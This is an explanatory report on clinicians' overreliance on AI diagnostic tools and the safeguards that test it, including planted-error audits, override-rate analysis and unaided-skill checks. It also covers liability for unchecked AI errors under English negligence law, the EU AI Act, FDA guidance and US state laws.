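In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested messages about responsibility with 96 physicians in China between December 2025 and January 2026. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own. The groups differed only in the messages about responsibility that the system showed them.

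| Message about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers are equally responsible | 49.6% |
| A reminder tied to disagreement with the AI | 71.7% |

The reminder improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, while telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. The timing may matter because a general statement does not identify which case needs attention. Physicians who received the reminder were also better at judging how likely they were to be right.

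The reminder may have improved accuracy by leading physicians to accept more correct AI advice rather than to catch more AI errors. Physicians who received it changed their diagnoses more often than those who received no message, and final accuracy combines both effects. Each group also had only 24 physicians, and the main analysis excluded nine others who failed attention checks.

A prompt that appears only when the clinician and the AI disagree can't help when both make the same mistake. It also takes a little time whenever it appears, and Liu and Wu warn that clinicians may start to ignore it. If a doctor disagrees with the AI 30 times a day and the prompt matters once, the doctor could easily learn to dismiss it by reflex, like the nurse with the false sepsis alerts. A hospital could limit prompts to disagreements with serious consequences, such as leaving a suspected pneumothorax untreated.

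### Training

In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 specialists in lung procedures in ten countries. Only 38% already knew the concept of automation bias, but 81% considered it clinically relevant after reading a definition.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) has published a training plan for doctors who use AI in endoscopy, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. It sets out what doctors need before they adopt AI, what their core training should include and how they should maintain their competence. Experts agreed on the plan through a Delphi process, voting on proposals over several rounds. The plan therefore reflects specialist opinion, and nobody appears to have tested whether doctors who complete the curriculum catch more AI errors.

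AI training alone seems unlikely to be enough. Planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, though they might have done worse without the training. Sánchez also cites older research on diagnosis, which found that gaps in knowledge cause about as many diagnostic failures as biased thinking does, and that teaching clinicians to avoid bias has had inconsistent results. A doctor who doesn't know what a small pneumothorax looks like can't spot an AI's mistake about one, even if she understands automation bias well.

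The evidence for training in the clinical task itself is somewhat stronger. Senior radiology residents who had completed a breast imaging placement rarely followed wrong risk estimates, and people with a wound-care certificate agreed less with wrong advice about wounds. But these findings compare existing groups, and people who choose extra training may have been more careful from the start.

Training can also teach specific checks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) recommends that sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, check that the software has placed its measuring points on the right part of the body and that the result is physically plausible, and measure again by hand if in doubt. Such checks are easier to practise and assess than a general instruction to be sceptical.

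### Periodic work without AI and audits of skill

Hospitals could schedule some work without AI so that clinicians keep practising their skills. In Marchi and Corbetta's survey, 84% of specialists supported training sessions without AI, and 70% supported formal rules that included a minimum number of procedures without it. Few centres in their field use AI, so most of these specialists were giving opinions about a problem they had not yet faced.

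Colonoscopy findings suggest that working without AI some of the time is not always enough to maintain skills. If unaided detection really did fall in Poland, AI-free days did not prevent it. Unaided detection did not fall at the Japanese centre, where half the rooms had no AI.

Working without AI to maintain skills can also harm patients. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points, its average effect in trials, doctors will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies they do without it. Clinicians can avoid this harm by practising on recorded cases or simulators. In specialties such as radiology, they can read an image unaided and then turn on the AI before signing the report.

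A hospital could audit whether skills are holding up by measuring each clinician's unaided work before introducing AI and at regular intervals afterwards. Ordinary practice may take a long time to provide enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, an audit would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and another 800 from afterwards. A department could reach that number, but few individual doctors could do so within a year.

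Testing clinicians on recorded cases with known answers would give results sooner, because every clinician could examine the same images. However, people who know they are being tested may search harder than usual, so the test could detect lost skill but miss lower vigilance.

### Planted errors

A hospital could measure vigilance by slipping known AI errors into ordinary work and recording how often staff catch them. For example, a radiologist's list could include a past X-ray on which the software is known to have missed a tumour. Researchers use this method in experiments, but no study appears to have tested it as a routine safeguard in a clinic.

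An estimate of one person's catch rate would be very uncertain. If a radiologist caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate would run from about 36% to 81%. If a department planted 100 errors across its staff's readings and they caught 60, the interval for the department's rate would be narrower, at roughly 50% to 70%, although the readings would not be fully independent.

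Planted errors might also keep people alert by making mistakes less rare. The measured catch rate would then be higher than it was before the programme began, and it might fall again if the hospital stopped planting errors. Staff might start looking for planted errors and reject more correct output, so the hospital would also need to count wrong rejections.

The main danger of testing staff with planted errors is that an error, such as a wrong dose, could reach a patient and cause harm if the software failed to intercept it. Hospitals should use past cases that no longer affect anyone's care, tell staff in advance that tests will occur, and remove each case before it enters a patient's record. They should also not use the results to punish staff, because staff might then concentrate on spotting the tests.

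### Why an override rate is not enough

Hospitals can easily record how often clinicians reject an AI's output, because the software already stores the output and the decision. But this override rate doesn't show whether clinicians reject the outputs that are incorrect.

Two departments can override an AI at the same rate and end up with very different numbers of errors. Suppose the AI gives each department 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and each department overrides 50, a rate of 5%. In the first department, the overrides correct 40 wrong answers but change ten right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 20 errors. In the second, they correct five wrong answers but change 45 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 90.

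Real clinicians can look very vigilant by this measure while making many mistakes. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* gives counts for dermatologists, apparently from the skin experiment described earlier, in which people mostly ignored good advice. In 1,953 decisions, either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The dermatologists rejected the AI's advice 1,245 times when it was right and 487 times when it was wrong, so only 28% of these 1,732 rejections were justified.

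In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who were told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers changed their diagnoses about as often as those who received the reminder, but their final accuracy was 22 points lower.

Hospitals should therefore count accepted errors and rejected correct answers separately. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) did this for two versions of an OpenAI model. With the basic version, physicians trusted 67 wrong outputs and distrusted 37 right ones. With an "agentic" version, which can carry out steps on its own, they trusted 49 wrong outputs and distrusted 5 right ones. Most of the reduction was in rejected correct answers, which a combined count would not have shown.

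Blind reviews of random samples of accepted and overridden outputs would show how often clinicians accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. At five minutes each, 100 reviews would take just over eight hours. A change in the override rate can show when to look more closely. If the rate drops from 8% to 2% in a month, the software may have improved or staff may have stopped checking.

### What hospitals do

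Hospitals say more about the risk of overdependence on AI than about how they test their safeguards against it. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) describes a review that the US health system Banner Health applies to every AI tool before trainees use it. This review could keep out poor tools, but it can't show whether trainees still catch an approved tool's errors a year after they start using it.

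At Duke Health, another US health system, chief health information officer Eric Poon has asked which skills clinicians need to retain. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said at a conference in New York, Tanner reports. His comment describes dependence on the technology, but asking which skills to retain does not amount to a programme to reduce that dependence.

Hospitals could test safeguards in real care. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which an LLM-based tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. In a similar trial, researchers could randomly assign clinics to use the same tool with or without a safeguard. They would need to measure errors caught as well as patients' health, because a better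 check might prevent too few injuries to detect within a few weeks.

### Should support differ between clinicians?

Age is a poor guide to an individual doctor's AI use, and no experiment has shown that it determines who follows wrong advice. It is the easiest basis for deciding who gets which support, but a course for everyone over 55 would include expert users and leave out a 30-year-old who has never used AI. There is still some argument for using age, because older doctors tend to use AI less and may need more help to benefit from it, while younger doctors will encounter more of its errors.

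Inexperienced clinicians generally follow wrong AI advice more often, so they might benefit most from answering before they see the AI's answer. Experienced clinicians may instead need help accepting correct advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found that more experienced participants relied less on AI, but warns that they may also fail to use accurate advice. A prompt that appears when they reject a high-confidence AI finding could address that. However, years in practice made no significant difference in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

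The task may matter more than the clinician's career stage. A consultant with 25 years in chest imaging is close to a beginner when she covers for a colleague who reads brain scans. Some AI outputs are also harder to check than others, so a clinician may need more support with treatment plans than with measurements.

Clinicians who are new to AI may need an introduction to it, whatever their age or seniority, because those without previous experience were the most likely to undertreat patients when software withheld its predictions. They will not necessarily learn the tool's weaknesses through regular use. Physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues still misjudged a drug after seeing the outcomes of 60 patients.

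The fairest approach is to test people on the task they do, with both correct and incorrect AI output, and to match support to their results. Until a hospital has those results, experience at the task and familiarity with the tool are better guides than age to how much support someone needs.

### An illustration: a radiology department

In this example, the department, its workload and the times are invented. Twelve radiologists and four residents read chest X-rays using software that marks suspected tumours and pneumothoraces. The department has one safeguard for each failure it wants to prevent.

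| Failure | Safeguard | Staff time per year | Sign that it needs changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents accept wrong marks | Residents record their findings before the marks appear, and the software never receives their answers | 30 seconds on 8,000 X-rays: 67 hours | Residents begin to reject correct marks |
| Readers overlook tumours the software missed | Each reader gets 25 past X-rays with unmarked tumours, mixed into ordinary work | 2 minutes on 400 readings: 13 hours | Readers catch fewer tumours than they do unaided |
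| Readers dismiss correct marks | A prompt asks for a reason when someone rejects a high-confidence mark | 10 seconds on 1,500 rejections: 4 hours | Readers give the same reason every time |
| Readers take a missing result to mean "normal" | The screen shows "not assessed: read without AI" | Almost none | Readers miss more on these X-rays than on similar ones read without AI |
| Readers lose the skill of reading alone | Each reader examines 40 past X-rays without AI twice a year | 1 minute on 1,280 readings: 21 hours | Scores fall below those from before the software arrived |
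| An update makes the software worse | Staff run the new version on 500 local X-rays with known findings before installing it | One 8-hour day | The new version misses tumours that the old one marked |

The plan takes about 113 hours a year, more than half of it because residents must answer first. The department could exempt residents from this rule if they reliably reject wrong marks and accept right ones in tests. The department includes similar unmarked tumours in both the planted cases and the unaided readings, so it can tell whether readers miss them because they lack the skill or because the software has made them less careful.

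The department would introduce the prompt for a randomly chosen half of its readers, then review a sample of their accepted and rejected marks after six months. If the prompt had not reduced the number of wrongly rejected marks, or had made readers accept more false ones, the department would remove it.

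## Who is responsible when an AI error goes unchecked?

At present, the clinician who made the decision or the hospital that employs them is usually responsible for an unchecked AI error. Clinicians can face a negligence claim for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice, and courts have given them little guidance on either. Some laws require a human check, or require developers to make one possible, but they do little to ensure that staff have the time and training to do it well.

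### Negligence in both directions

A patient who sues for negligence over a wrong decision generally has to show that the clinician's work fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. In England, the standard comes from two cases, Bolam and Bolitho. Doctors have a defence if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as they did (Bolam), unless that body's view doesn't stand up to logical analysis (Bolitho).

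These tests still apply when a doctor uses AI, according to guidance updated in September 2026 by NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England. But the courts have yet to clarify what the tests require in such cases. NHS Resolution expects arguments over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, used it as approved and took account of its known limitations. It tells clinicians to "always" check an AI's results before making a clinical decision.

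Suppose software marks a spot on a chest X-ray, the radiologist dismisses it, and the patient turns out to have lung cancer. The patient's lawyer can show the court the mark. If the radiologist instead accepts a false mark and the patient's lung collapses during a needless biopsy, the lawyer can ask why the radiologist didn't use her own judgement. Either decision might have been reasonable at the time.

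*Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues, 2026) gives disregarding a correct AI output as an example of improper use. But clinicians don't know which outputs are correct when they have to decide. About 88% of alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model were false, so a nurse who dismissed 100 of them would have been right about 88 times, and any lawsuits would come from the other 12.

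### How the standard of care moves

The standard of care depends partly on what other clinicians do, so it can change as AI use spreads. While few doctors use a tool, a doctor who follows its advice instead of giving the usual treatment will struggle to find colleagues who would have done the same, and one who ignores it and gives the usual treatment is easier to defend. Once most doctors use the tool, the opposite could be true, and a doctor might even have to explain why she never consulted it.

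That point may be further off than the figures for overall AI use suggest. In the AMA's 2026 survey, only 17% of US physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis, so a doctor who diagnoses without it is still doing what most colleagues do.

Professional bodies sometimes disagree about good practice. El‐Sayed and colleagues describe three positions on CADe in colonoscopy, based on largely the same evidence. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommended it, a *BMJ* guideline recommended against it, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. Under Bolam, an English endoscopist could probably defend either choice. If trials later showed that CADe prevented many deaths from cancer, a court might apply Bolitho and find it illogical to leave the software off.

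Doctors can influence what the standard becomes. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes advice from a team led by Nicholson Price of the University of Michigan Law School. The team suggested, among other things, that physicians learn when to use an available algorithm and how much to trust it.

### The first complaints and claims

Sokol wrote in September 2026 that NHS Resolution had received claims naming AI as a possible factor. He also wrote that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, had received referrals over doctors' misuse of AI. These are allegations, and AI may turn out to have played no part in the harm.

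Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises the Health Service Journal's published figures on the referrals. The GMC received eight complaints about eight doctors in 2025 and six about five doctors in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at triage, its first assessment, and investigated the other two. By July 2026, it had closed one investigation and the other was still open. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026, and one of the five led to a full investigation. The summary mentions no finding against any of these clinicians.

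Only eight of the 13,465 concerns the GMC assessed in 2025, about one in 1,700, involved alleged misuse of AI. It closed six of the eight, which was not unusually lenient given that it closed about 90% of all concerns at triage. But complaints are a poor measure of how often AI errors reach patients, because patients who don't know that AI drafted their notes are unlikely to blame it for a mistake.

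*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the software developer liable, because the developer's licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement therefore protected the company regardless of how well doctors checked the tool's results.

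Other courts may decide differently. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was speaking about AI in general. In medicine, the company that deploys the AI could be a hospital as well as a developer.

### Human oversight in the European Union

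The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices. A device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under EU device law, according to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software needs such an assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the Act's article on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to enable these people to "remain aware" of it.

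These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the EU has moved the date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The rules for devices could change again before August 2028, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

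Awareness of automation bias is a limited safeguard, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer could explain automation bias clearly in the manual, but a hospital could still give a radiologist too little time to look at each scan.

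The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis.

### Decision support in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and that the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so CADe remains a device.

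To qualify for the exemption, software must also let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. It can qualify even if no one does the review. An LLM that cites its sources might meet this condition, although the CORA experiment suggested that citations can also mislead.

The FDA's new guidance is more relaxed about software that gives only one recommendation. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026), the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define. A clinician who sees a single option has nothing to compare it with unless she thinks of an alternative.

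Lawyers describe the FDA's guidance on automation bias differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions. The law firm AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns of automation bias and regulates software for time-critical decisions. They may both be right, because the removed passage concerned whether software merely supports a clinician's decision, while AGG connects the remaining warning to the separate requirement for independent review.

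Federal anti-discrimination rules also require physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA. That could be difficult for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, because discrimination often shows up only in data on thousands of patients.

### State laws that require a review

Some states require clinicians to review AI output. Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. Since 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required a disclaimer on AI-written messages about a patient's care, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

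California's exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone review each message, but it removes the warning that might have prompted the patient to check. If the reviewer only skims the message, the patient gets no warning and little protection from the review. Neither state sets a minimum time for a review.

Rules elsewhere vary a good deal. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) calls US regulation of AI a "patchwork" in which most rules cover all sectors and do not mention healthcare.

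### Does a duty to review produce a real review?

No study appears to have compared how many AI errors clinicians catch before and after a law requires them to review AI output. The closest evidence is an experiment by Liu and Wu, in which telling physicians that they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy. A message on a screen is much less frightening than a lawsuit, so a real legal duty might have more effect. It might also lead doctors to order extra tests to protect themselves.

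Doctors already expect to be held responsible for what they sign, but this has not made their checks reliable. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

Lack of time is one obstacle to checking AI output. Suppose a family doctor sees 25 patients a day and needs two minutes to check each AI-drafted note, or 50 minutes in total. If her clinic bought the AI scribe to fit in more appointments, she may have only ten minutes. Her signature would not show which notes she had checked and which she had only skimmed, and she would be legally responsible for all of them.

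Many clinicians also lack clear rules. In a survey by Doximity, which sells AI tools to doctors, only 8% of US physicians said that their institution's process for AI decisions was clear and that they understood its policies. Some of the others may work at institutions that have policies but explain them badly. The Atlanta hospital where most of the surveyed clinicians used AI had no approved tool to train them on.

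*AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a toolkit that advises employers to set rules for permitted and prohibited uses of AI, an oversight process, and training requirements for staff. The article doesn't show how many health systems have adopted any of these measures.

Doctors may not feel that they need more training. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* describes interviews, commissioned by the regulator, in which doctors recognised AI's risks but felt confident in managing them. The researchers interviewed only doctors who had used AI in the past year, and their confidence is weak evidence of skill.

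### The case for and against liable clinicians

Clinicians can examine the patient and notice facts that the AI lacks. A doctor who could never be liable for an AI's mistake would have one less reason to look for it. El‐Sayed and colleagues report that the Japan Gastroenterological Endoscopy Society holds that clinicians remain responsible because AI currently only supports their decisions. The GMC takes a similar view of doctors who use AI.

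The AMA objects that doctors cannot catch some errors. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician might have no way to check those inputs. In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim reports.

The protection would depend largely on what "as intended" means. If a product's instructions require the doctor to verify every result, a doctor who missed an error might not count as having used it as intended, and the protection would be worth little. If the law disregarded such instructions, it could protect a doctor who never checked the results.

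British organisations that defend doctors have made similar arguments. The Medical Protection Society says doctors should not automatically be liable when someone else's tool contributes to harm, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. MDDUS's *AI in the NHS must support doctors* adds that AI should not "transfer new risks" onto doctors. Both organisations, like the AMA, represent doctors' interests, but they may still be right about errors a doctor cannot see.

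### Liability for hospitals and developers

Hospitals choose the AI tools, set staffing levels and decide how many scans a radiologist reads in a day. They can also look for failures across thousands of patients, which an individual clinician can't do. The AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a product that causes harm. Hospitals say they often can't examine these systems well enough to find the flaws, and they generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance.

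In the NHS, the hospital carries much of the financial risk. NHS Resolution considers claims far more likely to be brought against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against the developer. Its schemes cover staff who use unapproved AI to treat NHS patients as part of their job, but do not cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence. This gives hospitals a financial reason to find out which AI tools their staff use.

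Developers know the most about how they built and tested a system, and one correction they make can protect patients in every hospital that uses it. The AMA wants laws that require developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Some developers already accept liability. El‐Sayed and colleagues give the example of Digital Diagnostics, whose software screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician's review. The case for making the developer pay is strongest for this kind of software, because no doctor has a chance to catch the error.

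The case for holding developers responsible is weaker when a hospital uses a tool on the wrong patients or gives it to staff who have no time to check it. AdvaMed, which represents US device makers, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Suing developers can also be hard. NHS Resolution warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, and a cancer that software missed might not be found for years.

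Contracts can shift the cost again through indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses. A hospital could therefore end up paying for a developer's mistake. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets these clauses. NHS Resolution advises NHS organisations to require manufacturers to hold suitable cover and to agree in advance how to recover money from them.

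Sharing responsibility with developers may make physicians less accurate. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who read that they and the developers were equally responsible were less accurate than those who read nothing about responsibility. The experiment was small, so it justifies testing how hospitals explain shared liability to staff but doesn't justify rejecting shared liability.

The UK may soon change how it regulates AI in healthcare. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on the subject.

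Sweden and New Zealand compensate patients without requiring them to prove that a particular person was at fault. A patient whose cancer was missed would not have to work out whether the radiologist, the hospital or the developer was to blame. These payments would not by themselves prevent further errors, and the hospital would still need to find out what went wrong. To do that, it would need to know which version of the software was running on the day of the scan, which NHS Resolution already advises organisations to record.
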